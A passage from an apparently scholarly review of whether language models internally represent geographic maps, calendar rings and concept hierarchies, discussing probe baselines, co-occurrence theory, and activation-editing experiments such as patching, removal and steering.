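| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 |

Every score is worse than always guessing the average of all the places would get, but that average couldn't be calculated from any probe's training data, which always left out one continent. If the five continents had equal numbers of places, the average of the other four would be 5/4 as far from the missing continent's centre as the overall average is, so the squared distance would be 25/16 as large. If differences between continents made up 90% of the variance, a probe that always guessed the average of its training places would have an R² of −(25/16 − 1) × 0.9, or about −0.5.

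The real continents differ in size. With Barenholtz's counts and approximate positions for their centres, this guess would score roughly −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2 scores slightly higher, and GloVe scores lower. Very little carries over from four continents to the fifth, but the language models' predictions aren't as bad as the negative scores make them look.

The longitude test could also fail to detect a perfect globe, because longitude wraps around. In the previous section's example, the vectors contain exactly cos θ and sin θ for longitude θ. If the training places are spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees east, the best linear rule for longitude is 90 − 73 cos θ, in degrees. New Orleans is at 90 degrees west, where the cosine is zero, so the rule puts it at 90 degrees east, the longitude of Bangladesh. This error of 180 degrees is the largest possible in longitude.

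Llama-2's median longitude error for the missing Americas was 152 degrees, so this error is not evidence against a globe. Pythia's error for Oceania was 181 degrees, although two points on Earth can differ by at most 180 degrees of longitude. Feuerstein and colleagues also mention that the world's three dimensions make geography harder to recover. A better version of the test would use jacob_drori's three-dimensional targets, which would let a probe recover the example's location for New Orleans exactly.

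Latitude doesn't wrap around, so the probe's errors there are stronger evidence against a single global map. Llama-2's median latitude error was 34 degrees when Europe was left out of the probe's training data and 54 when Oceania was, compared with 3 degrees under a random split. Europe is far north of most other places in the data and Oceania is far south, so the probe had to extrapolate beyond its training range in both cases. When Asia, which lies between them, was left out, the error was only 6.5 degrees. If the model had a single direction for north, the probe should have extrapolated much better. The model might still have a good map of each continent but no coordinate system shared between them.

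### Two readings

Barenholtz argues that a probe's accuracy, even on held-out places, can't be used to tell a representation of the world from a record of which words go together. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so word associations are well suited to sorting places by country, and that is enough for a high R². The language models' advantage is smallest in ordering places within a country and in locating one region relative to a distant one, where a map should be most useful.

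The same numbers can also be read more favorably. Llama-2 gets only a name, has to work out which place it refers to, and still locates half of the places within 758 km. Its vectors also contain a good deal of order within countries that the usual probe doesn't use. If static vectors contain a blurred map, text may teach even simple methods some geography, and larger models may learn it better. In a comment on jacob_drori's post, gwern calls this "a modus ponens/tollens thing". People who are sure that Word2Vec has no world model conclude that language models needn't have one either, while others could take the maps as a reason to think better of Word2Vec.

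Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model actually represents places in a hierarchical mesh, in which each place is a combination of nearby reference points at several levels of detail. This is similar to a hierarchy of place marks, so the remaining disagreement between the readings is over whether the reference points are themselves arranged like the places they stand for. If they are, the model's vectors for Kenya and Peru differ in a way that reflects where both are. The missing continents suggest that this arrangement is poor over long distances in a 7B model, at least along the north–south axis.

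Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world. His comparison favors the entity vectors, because each one already identifies a particular place and because they were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the dataset. Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage because they ignore word order. He also tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, while the strongest claims are about larger ones. A larger model could have a more coherent map, although Gurnee and Tegmark's results for missing countries hardly changed between 7B and 70B.

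### A report sheet for a map

A reader could judge most of these objections if a published map came with five lines of information. The last column gives this information for Llama-2-7B, with latitude before longitude where there are two values.

| Line | What to report | Llama-2-7B, world places |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline on the same items | R² of static word vectors and, where they exist, entity vectors | 0.89 and 0.90; GloVe 0.48 and 0.55; entity vectors 0.79 and 0.79 |
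| Group-mean rule | R² from the average coordinates of each place's true country | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Within-group correlation | The usual probe, then a new probe without country information | 0.35 and 0.23, then 0.55 and 0.53 |
| Held-out regions | Proximity error for missing countries; R² for missing continents | 0.170; −0.22 and −0.64 |
| Error in kilometres | Median, beside the best baseline's | 758 km; entity vectors 2,448 km |

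The groups should match the scale of the map, such as states for a map of the United States and boroughs or neighbourhoods for a map of New York. Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole groups, as Barenholtz's do, because places in the same country tend to share errors and so aren't independent evidence.

The test on held-out regions needs the most care. Choosing the best layer using data from every continent leaks information about the held-out continent into the test, so Barenholtz fixed the layer in advance, 60% of the way through the model. The score should appear beside that of a probe that always predicts the average location in its training data, since both 0.5 and an R² of zero are misleading comparisons here.

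Success on regions in the training data doesn't show that a method will work on new ones. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* trained models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Coordinates written as text worked best for locations in the training data, while a continuous encoding of position worked better in regions left out of it.

The same study compares its models with nearest-neighbour retrieval, which reuses the description of a nearby training location. An equivalent baseline for a map takes little extra computation. It gives each held-out place the coordinates of the training place with the most similar vector, and its score is the median error in kilometres. This baseline uses only local similarity, without any directions for north or east. If its error is as low as the probe's, the map is evidence that the model groups neighbouring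 places together, but only the results on held-out regions can support the claim that north and east are directions in the model's space.

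## Why ordinary text yields circles, maps and hierarchies

Static word vectors contain a blurred map of the world, although they are built only from counts of which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues explain how these counts can produce maps, rings and curves. In ordinary text, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The same is true of years and their distance in time, and of places and their geographic distance. Embeddings compress these counts, and the compression best preserves waves that vary slowly along the calendar, the timeline or the map.

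### From counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of all these pairs that consist of words i and j, and $P_i$ the share of word i overall. If two words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The association between them is

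$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

This is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −0.67 when they do so half as often.

According to earlier work by some of the same researchers, training Word2Vec is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose inner products match this table. If each vector has d numbers, the best solution uses the d strongest eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. PCA does the same calculation on a table of similarities, so a pattern in the counts leads directly to a shape on the plot. For their tests, Karkada and colleagues computed the vectors from the table without running Word2Vec, so the tests check whether Wikipedia's counts have the right pattern, but not how good the approximation is.

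The main assumption is translation symmetry:

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

The association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and February should be as closely associated as November and December. The proofs also assume that the words are evenly spaced, that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, and that M has no negative eigenvalues. The last assumption is false for Wikipedia, where about half the eigenvalues are negative. A weaker version of the theory allows for negative eigenvalues, but predictions made from the raw counts usually match only the relative sizes of the waves, not their overall size.

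The section on PCA showed why such a table gives a ring when the ends meet and an arch when they don't. The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a coordinate. If x runs from −1 to 1, then

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x-\frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2}+\frac{\sin 3\pi x}{3}-\dots\right)$$

A linear probe is a weighted sum, so it can add up the waves in this way. One wave gives an R² of 0.61, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. Karkada and colleagues prove that, on an idealised grid, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. This would help explain why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes put places in roughly the right order with few components but needed many more for accurate coordinates.

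Real places aren't evenly spaced, so there is no formula for their waves. Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that association fades with distance.

### How close the fit is

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with the Wikipedia vectors and with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, which turns whole texts into vectors. The ring of months, the rippled curve of years and the slow waves across the United States appeared in the models as predicted.

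They judged the agreement mostly by eye and chose the state model's two settings the same way. For Gemma's states, they left out the strongest component because it separated two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. Some of the misfits support the theory. The Wikipedia curve has kinks at the two world wars because so much is written about those years that the symmetry breaks down. "May" is out of place on the ring of static vectors because it's also a verb, but in Gemma it takes its expected place once the prompt makes clear that it's a month.

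Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for month names using a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average association at each interval accounted for 87% of the variance between pairs of months. On the first four components, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the names were shuffled. The shuffled score is above zero because the comparison first rotates the prediction to fit. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, compared with 30 under perfect symmetry.

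The same researchers extended the theory to a sphere. If association fades smoothly with the angle between two points, the three leading components are the points' x, y and z coordinates, which form a globe. They tested this on stars and other celestial objects, using four astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens. The objects' recovered and true positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55. This is good evidence that text can contain a sphere, but because the books were chosen as guides to the sky, we can infer little from it about how often ordinary text does.

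All the proofs are about word embeddings. Language models have been observed to show the same shapes, and the same explanation is plausible for them because there is evidence that they learn pairwise statistics before more complicated ones. Barenholtz found a large overlap between the information about places in static word vectors and in Llama-2's activations. When he removed the part of the activations that static vectors could predict, R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. Much of the overlap is information about which country each place is in, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of vector share a detailed map.

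### Removing the months' own counts

The ring of months could reflect only how often each pair of months occurs together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting the association between every pair of months in the table to zero. Their abstract describes the test as removing all sentences that contain two months, but they didn't delete any text or retrain a language model. Deleting those sentences would also have removed co-occurrences of other words, such as "January" and "snow", wherever a second month appeared in the same sentence.

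They computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the edited table. The months, excluding "May", still formed a ring in calendar order. The inner products of their vectors were also close to the erased associations.

A small invented example shows how this is possible. Each number is the association between a month and an ordinary word.

| | ski | blossom | beach | harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
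| April | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| July | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| October | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

If we treat each row as a vector, January is 2 units from both April and October, and 2.83 units from July. The four months form the corners of a square, in calendar order, although the table contains no comparisons between months.

In the real data, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers identified seasonal words by how well their associations with the months followed the calendar, which made those words more likely to succeed. The test with the full vocabulary doesn't have this problem.

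Karkada and colleagues explain the result with an unseen variable, the time of year t. Each word i has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common:

$$P(i\mid t)=P_i\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose that, once we know the date, the occurrence of one word tells us nothing more about another. Averaging over the year then gives

$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\,\bigl(1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr)$$

where K depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. For example, if each word's frequency rises and falls by 80% over the year as a cosine wave, K is a cosine wave of height 0.32. Words from the same season occur together 32% more often than chance, and words from opposite seasons 32% less often. Translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of the seasons and needn't be a special fact about the names of months.

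The ring is therefore also hard to destroy. Erasing the 12-by-12 block changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Every association is between −2 and 2, so the erasure can't change any eigenvalue by more than 24, whereas the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. An embedding with 1,000 numbers per vector keeps only the strongest patterns, so it can capture little of a change confined to twelve words. With 25,000 numbers per vector, it could reproduce the erased block exactly.

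Maps probably arise in a similar way. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name varies with the place's longitude. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to words like "purdue" and "ucla". None of these words specifies a location, but many of them together could place a name roughly on the map, even if the name never occurred near another place name.

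This is evidence against the idea that embeddings store pair counts one by one. After the edit, a list of counts would have contained no information about a pair of months, but the compressed vectors still gave a good estimate, based on the counts for other word pairs.

Researchers have found something similar in trained networks. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the individual links of a large graph with many long arms extending from a central point. The training data also included complete paths along some arms, and the networks learned to give the path to the end of other arms, for which they had been trained only on separate links. The networks' vectors for points in the graph reflected how far apart those points were,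 even for points that had never appeared together. A lookup table of links would have fitted the training data just as well, and the researchers don't know why the networks learned a geometric arrangement instead. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, not natural language.

### Hierarchies of concepts

The account of months and places relies on distance along a line or a surface. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use distance in a hierarchy instead. Their hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database in which each noun is linked to a more general one, so "bird" is under "animal" and "animal" is under "organism". Words closer together in the hierarchy occur together more often on average, and the association falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them.

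Suppose "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If the association between two words depends only on the number of links between them, swapping the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch leaves the table unchanged. So one eigenvector can be positive for plants, negative for animals and zero for "organism". Another can separate flowers from trees and be zero everywhere else. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading contrast between two large branches has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the contrast between two smaller branches, so the components divide the hierarchy from the top down.

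Their fitted curve for these organism words is $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where d is the number of links between two words. If the embeddings followed this curve exactly, the contrast between plants and animals would account for 26% of the variance in PCA. Three other components would account for about 17% each: flowers against trees, birds against fish, and general words against specific ones. A two-dimensional plot can show the first contrast and only one of these three, or a mixture of them, so even a perfect hierarchy of seven words wouldn't look like a family tree.

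Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many hierarchies of 15 words, using word vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. In both, the leading components matched the predictions much better than when the words were shuffled. The test left out words with several meanings. It also doesn't show how a language model represents a concept in context, because unembeddings don't change with the sentence.

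Park and colleagues had suggested a different reason for this geometry. Changing a bird into a fish should leave it an animal, so a useful model should represent the difference between "bird" and "animal" in a direction perpendicular to "animal". Nava and Wyart found approximately the same right angles in vectors calculated from their exponential curve alone. They conclude that the arrangement "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their result shows that usefulness isn't needed to explain the right angles, but it may also have shaped them in Gemma. The two explanations predict nearly the same pattern, and nobody changed Gemma's training to tell them apart.

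A hierarchy of concepts is different from the syntax tree of a sentence. A dog is an animal in every sentence, so a fixed vector can represent that. Syntactic links depend on the sentence. "The dog that chased the cat slept" and "The cat that the dog chased slept" contain the same words, but the subject of "slept" is "dog" in the first and "cat" in the second. Static vectors give the same points for both sentences, so any tree recovered from those points alone must also be the same. Pair counts can help identify words that often go together, but finding the links in a particular sentence requires context.

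The distances also grow differently. The structural probe tests for squared distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 between words that are one, two, three and four links apart. With Nava and Wyart's curve, the squared distances level off quickly, in the ratio 1 : 1.29 : 1.38 : 1.40, so distant relatives are only slightly farther apart than siblings.

### Merely statistics, or a usable map?

Some people conclude from this work that the maps are merely statistics of text, and others that a model acquires a usable map by learning those statistics. Karkada and colleagues lean towards the second view and speak of "a form of perceptual grounding", because a model trained only on text can represent colours in a colour wheel.

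The two conclusions are largely the same about where the maps come from, but they differ on what a model can do with them. A map derived from counts can still be useful, since surveyors also make maps from lists of measurements. Showing again that static vectors contain a map won't settle what a model can do with it.

Barenholtz suggests testing with items whose location conflicts with the words around them. For instance, a passage could describe an invented town 300 km due south of Berlin, with a German name and German-speaking residents. The town would be in the Czech Republic, but almost every word would be associated with Germany. If a probe trained on ordinary places put the town near Plzeň, the model would have combined the direction and distance with learned information about Berlin, as a usable map would allow. If the probe put it in the middle of Germany, word associations would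 be the better explanation. The test should use many such towns, with directions that lead both into and out of the country the words suggest.

Changing the training text would help to show which statistics a language model needs. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, did this for numbers by training models with about 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text. With the original text, the vectors for 0 to 999 had strong waves that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a linear probe could usually read a number's last digit. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only how common each number was, the waves remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. An LSTM, an older type of network, also had the waves, but the probe failed on its vectors even with the original text.

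Word frequencies alone can produce a wave pattern, and two networks trained on the same text can differ, with one developing readable structure and the other none. A similar experiment on the months of the year would train one language model on text without sentences that mention two months, and another on the same text with the seasonal words also scrambled. If the ring appeared only in the first model, that would support the seasonal explanation much more directly than the edited table does.

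A model may not use a ring in its calculations, even if the ring comes from the seasons and is easy to read. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

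## Testing whether the model uses the tree or the map

A probe may find a tree or a map that the model doesn't use, like the ring of months in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by matrices of learned weights. If those matrices send a direction to zero, nothing along that direction affects the answer. The probe has its own weights, so it can still read the direction perfectly.

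Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that structural matches are so common that one counts as a representation only if the system uses it to succeed at some task. The standard example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. In several models of route planning, the links between these cells let the rat find a short path. Williams also cites Lee and Calder's condition that success should depend on how closely the internal structure resembles the real one. This suggests an experiment in which researchers distort the map inside a language model. If the model relies on that map, its answers should change to match the distortion.

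### Three ways to edit an activation

Let h be an activation, and let u be a direction of length 1 that a probe reads. The inner product u·h is the activation's position along u. Researchers can edit this position in three ways.

| Test | New activation | Prediction if the model uses u |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | h − (u·h)u | Answers that need the property get worse |
| Push | h + αu | Answers shift further as α grows |
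| Substitute | h + (u·h₂ − u·h)u | Answers become those for the other item, h₂ |

Removal sets the position to zero, a value that may never occur in the model, so setting it to the average over many items is usually safer. Substitution often replaces the whole vector instead of one direction. This method, called activation patching, also copies everything else in the other item's vector.

Two equally accurate probes can supply different directions u and lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose each place's vector has two numbers, a and b, both equal to its latitude, and later layers read only a. A probe that reads only b is perfectly accurate, but removing b changes no answers. A probe with a penalty on large weights splits its weight equally between a and b. Removing its direction turns every vector into (0, 0), so later layers can no longer read latitude.

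An edit that makes answers worse may have damaged the activation, so researchers should repeat it with random directions, either removing the same number of directions or moving the activation the same distance. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 with any given direction. A random edit therefore barely changes the activation along the few directions where real activations vary most. A fairer control removes the same amount of variance using a direction that encodes something else, such as whether a place is a lake.

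The other control is an unrelated task. After an edit to Lyon's location, the model should still identify Lyon as a city and complete a sentence about something else.

A negative result is ambiguous too. A different token's vector may contain another copy of the information, or later layers may compute it again. Removing a direction also leaves any non-linear trace of the property in place.

### Interventions on syntax

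In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly removed information about a grammatical property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's vectors. They trained a linear classifier to read the property, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left, until no linear classifier could read the property. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

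The random control is essential because the procedure can remove a large part of the space. For a property with 40 categories, each round can remove up to 40 directions, so ten rounds could remove 400 of the smaller BERT's 768. Elazar and colleagues compared the resulting damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much BERT's predictions depended on that property. However, their properties were mostly labels of individual words, so the experiment doesn't test whether BERT uses distances across a whole tree.

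Tucker and colleagues (2021) tested tree distance more directly in *What if This Modified That?* They edited BERT's activations step by step until a probe decoded a different tree from them. Each step used the gradient of the probe's error, which shows how a small change in each activation would affect that error. In "She saw the man with the telescope", for example, "with" can depend on "saw" or on "man". If an edit towards the second tree makes the model more likely to answer that the man had the telescope, the edited distances evidently affect how it interprets the sentence, because general damage wouldn't consistently favour the intended reading.

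Tucker and colleagues concluded that some BERT-based models use a representation resembling tree distance. A probe can also recover a tree from models that showed no sign of using one. Those models may still use a tree, because gradient edits can make small changes that alter the probe's output without changing the directions the model uses.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with better probe scores also have better grammar. It compared 32 open models on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Probe scores did not predict how well models did on these pairs.

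This result is a good reason not to treat UUAS as a measure of grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence that models don't use their trees, because the study compared models without editing their activations. Every model could depend on its own tree, and their probe scores could still differ for another reason, such as how well each model's vectors suit a linear probe.

### Neurons for space and time

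Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons in Llama-2 that might use the directions found by their map probes. A neuron multiplies an activation by one set of weights and, if the result is large enough, adds a second set of weights to the activation. The researchers searched for neurons with either set pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe. Some of these neurons' weights predicted the locations of both cities and natural features fairly well on their own.

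Gurnee and Tegmark call this "very strong evidence" that the model uses spatial and temporal features, because the neurons were trained only to help predict the next token. But they selected these neurons from hundreds of thousands by using the probe, which was trained on coordinates. A neuron that responds to location could also respond to climate, language or continent, all of which vary with location.

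Their clearest intervention concerns time. They took a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose weights gave a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, and fixed its output at a range of values. Each prompt named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token gave the decade. Changing this neuron alone changed the most likely decade for one song, one film and one book. Nine random neurons from the same layer served as a control. The experiment shows that the neuron can affect the dates the model predicts, but it isn't evidence about places.

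For places, Gurnee and Tegmark set each of two "space neurons" to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts in which its predictions worsened most. When they zeroed one neuron, all ten contexts were about climate, and in seven the model had to predict a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, which makes the correct token about eight times less likely. When they zeroed the other neuron, the correct token was "Europe" in five of the ten contexts.

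These examples are consistent with the two neurons having a role in geography, but the neurons could have that role without encoding coordinates. A neuron that marks tropical places would help the model predict climate codes, and one that marks European places would help it predict "Europe". The lists also contain only the worst cases from a large amount of text. We can't tell how specialised the two neurons are without their average effect on geographical and other text, and the same lists for random neurons.

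When Gurnee and Tegmark set the neuron from the decade experiment to zero, only two of the ten worst predictions were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in album or song titles. The model may use a date to recall a title, or the neuron may have several functions.

### Moving a city inside the model

Chen and colleagues tested the world map most directly. They gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and took the activation of the name's last token at layer 12. They then used the gradient of a location probe to edit the activation until the probe's predicted location moved either closer to the true location or farther from it. The model continued from the edited activation and predicted the country.

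| Change after 80 steps | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | +0.18 points | −50 points |
| Correct country in the top five | +0.35 points | −70 points |
| Average score of the correct country | +0.012 | −9.25 |

Moving activations away from the true location reduced both kinds of accuracy to nearly zero, while moving them towards it corrected only about one more city in 550. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the small gains were statistically significant. They suggest that the gains were small because the model was already close to its best performance, but a fall of 50 points to nearly zero means that it was initially right only about half the time. If wrong locations had caused many of the errors, correcting them should have helped more.

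The edits may also have had very different sizes. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target removes a fixed share of the remaining error, and each step away adds the same share. If the share is 5%, 80 steps towards the target reduce the error to 2% of its original size, while 80 steps away multiply it by 50. The steps away therefore move the activation about 49 times as far, possibly well outside the range that the later layers can handle. We would expect the collapse if the model uses its coordinates, but also if the edit simply destroyed the activation.

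One could separate these explanations by applying edits of the same length in other directions and by asking questions unrelated to location. Chen and colleagues used random noise as a control only in a different experiment, and they left unrelated tasks to future work.

In another experiment, researchers trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving activations in earlier layers towards the city's true location steadily improved the classifier's accuracy, moving them away reduced it, and adding random noise made no difference. These results look less like the effect of damaging the activations, but the answers come from the classifier, which may rely on information that the model doesn't use when it answers by itself.

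The most informative edit moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. General damage is unlikely to produce this pattern, but a model with separate marks for each country and no map could.

In the earlier example with country marks for France, Egypt and Peru, the probe's rule was "latitude = 46a + 27b − 10c". A Peruvian place has the vector (0, 0, 1), so the probe gives it latitude −10. The shortest edit that changes this latitude to 46 moves the vector along (46, 27, −10), to roughly (0.87, 0.51, 0.81). A model that answers with the country whose mark is largest would now answer "France". Egypt's mark rises as well, much as Brazil's score rose along with Argentina's. The probe learned from the training coordinates that France and Egypt are north of Peru, and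 the edit put that arrangement into the vector.

An edit inside a country would be a better test. A researcher could train the probe only on French places, move Marseille to the latitude of Lille, and ask the model whether Marseille is north or south of Paris. Country marks can't produce the correct change in the answer, because the country stays the same. A researcher could also leave Argentina out of the probe's training data and then push Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. If the vectors contain only separate country marks, the push can't raise Argentina's mark, because the probe gives that mark no weight.

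### Steering in toy scenes

Small invented scenes avoid most of the associations of real places. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. They trained probes to recognise the relations and used PCA to reduce the probes' directions to three dimensions. They then added one of the resulting directions to the activation of the last token and asked the model where the object was. A trial succeeded if the model named the direction they had added.

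| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation when it generates text. The results for "above", "below" and "left" are too consistent to be luck. But the vectors come from sentences that contain these words, and the model only has to produce the matching word. The edit might therefore make the word "above" more likely without changing where the model represents the cup. A more convincing test would ask questions that can't be answered with the word "above" alone. If the edit moves the cup above the table, the model's answers should also place the table below the cup and allow a ball rolling off the cup to land on the table. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how often an edit makes the model name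 a spatial relation by accident.

They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse. Another possibility is that a vector derived from the three-dimensional picture may miss whatever the model uses for "behind". In a full model of space, "behind" should point exactly opposite to "in front". At layer 24, "behind" and the reverse of "in front" are only 6 degrees apart after the reduction to three dimensions, but 84 degrees apart in the original space. For "left" and "right", the corresponding angle in the original space is only 15 degrees. The three-dimensional picture thus shows "behind" and "in front" as near opposites, although they aren't in the original space.

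*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested harder problems with better controls. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to choose the final position after a series of moves, rotations and reflections. Replacing its activations in the middle layers with those for a different position shifted its answers towards that position. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers.

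An and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. On a task about turning left and right, removing spatial features lowered accuracy by 29%, but that figure is hard to interpret because the Qwen models had answered only 23% to 28% of those questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The drop therefore can't be 29 percentage points. Different tasks shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features, which suggests that the model has several partial methods rather than a single map for all of them.

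### A chain of links or a set of coordinates

Substitution can also test how a model combines relations. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied 11 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on family trees, orderings and similar tasks. Consider these two prompts:

- "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."
- "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."

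In the first prompt, Carol is Alice's granddaughter, and in the second she is Alice's sister. Qin and colleagues ran the model on the first prompt but replaced the activations for "Beth has daughter Carol" with those from the second. If the model had already computed Carol's relation to Alice and stored it in those activations, it should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, it should combine that with the first prompt's link between Alice and Beth and still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

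The answers generally matched "granddaughter". The models therefore seem to store relations mainly as separate links and combine them when a question requires it, without placing everyone in a shared coordinate system. The clearest exceptions were in the family-tree task, where some answers shifted towards the other prompt.

In a further edit, Qin and colleagues changed some of the stored information that the model retrieves when it needs Alice's name. The model then gave contradictory answers, still naming Beth as Alice's daughter but now naming Daisy as Beth's mother. If the model had used a single map of the family, both answers would have changed together.

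These models learned the relations from a short prompt, whereas Llama-2 learned the locations of cities during training, so the results may not apply to the world map. They still show that a model can answer questions about a layout correctly without coordinates. A similar experiment with "Arden is north of Belford; Belford is east of Corwick" could test whether models handle spatial descriptions in the same way.

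### Maps implied by a model's answers

Researchers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with a single map, without examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always suggested legal turns. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes included streets that don't exist, and the models performed poorly when forced to take detours. A model can therefore give good routes on ordinary journeys without having a coherent map. These models were trained only on routes, so the result is only weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text.

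*How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave language models the coordinates of points on a grid and asked whether each point was land or water. It then drew a world map for each model, colouring each point by the probability of "land". The larger models' maps showed recognisable continents.

The coastlines could not have come from a probe, because none was used, but the grid determined where each answer appeared. A model that had only a long list of coordinates labelled land or water could therefore produce the same picture without representing which points are neighbours. The models were also given coordinates and answered "land" or "water", whereas the probes predict coordinates from names. A score for such a map needs to be compared with the baseline of always answering "water", which would be right for about 71% of points spread evenly over the globe.

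A model that relies on a list of places fails on places the list doesn't cover. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* trained models on neighbourhood descriptions from Airbnb listings, then asked them to describe regions left out of the training data. The table gives results for GPT-OSS in Los Angeles. The score measures how similar in meaning a description is to the real one, and a randomly chosen training description scores 0.441.

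| Method | Regions in training | Regions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the four nearest training locations | – | 0.521 |
| Coordinates written as text | 0.558 | 0.533 |
| Continuous encoding of the location | 0.556 | 0.552 |

With coordinates written as text, the model did slightly better than copying from neighbouring locations would have, which is modest evidence that it learned how neighbourhoods vary across the city. With the continuous encoding, it did almost as well in the new regions as before, but that encoding gives nearby locations similar vectors before they reach the language model, so part of the map comes from the researchers. The result is good evidence that language models can use a map they are given, but weaker evidence that they build one from text.

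The same study tested the usefulness of the generated descriptions by adding them to the training data of a separate model that locates places from descriptions. In London, this model's best guesses, covering 1% of the city, contained the true location 55.1% of the time without any added descriptions. This rose to 55.5% with descriptions copied from neighbouring places and to 56.0% with the best language model's descriptions. The language model therefore added at most a little geographical information beyond what the neighbouring places' descriptions provided.

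### The strongest claim from each test

| Test, with its controls | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Removal hurts relevant answers more than matched removals, and spares unrelated ones | The model needs something in those directions for this task |
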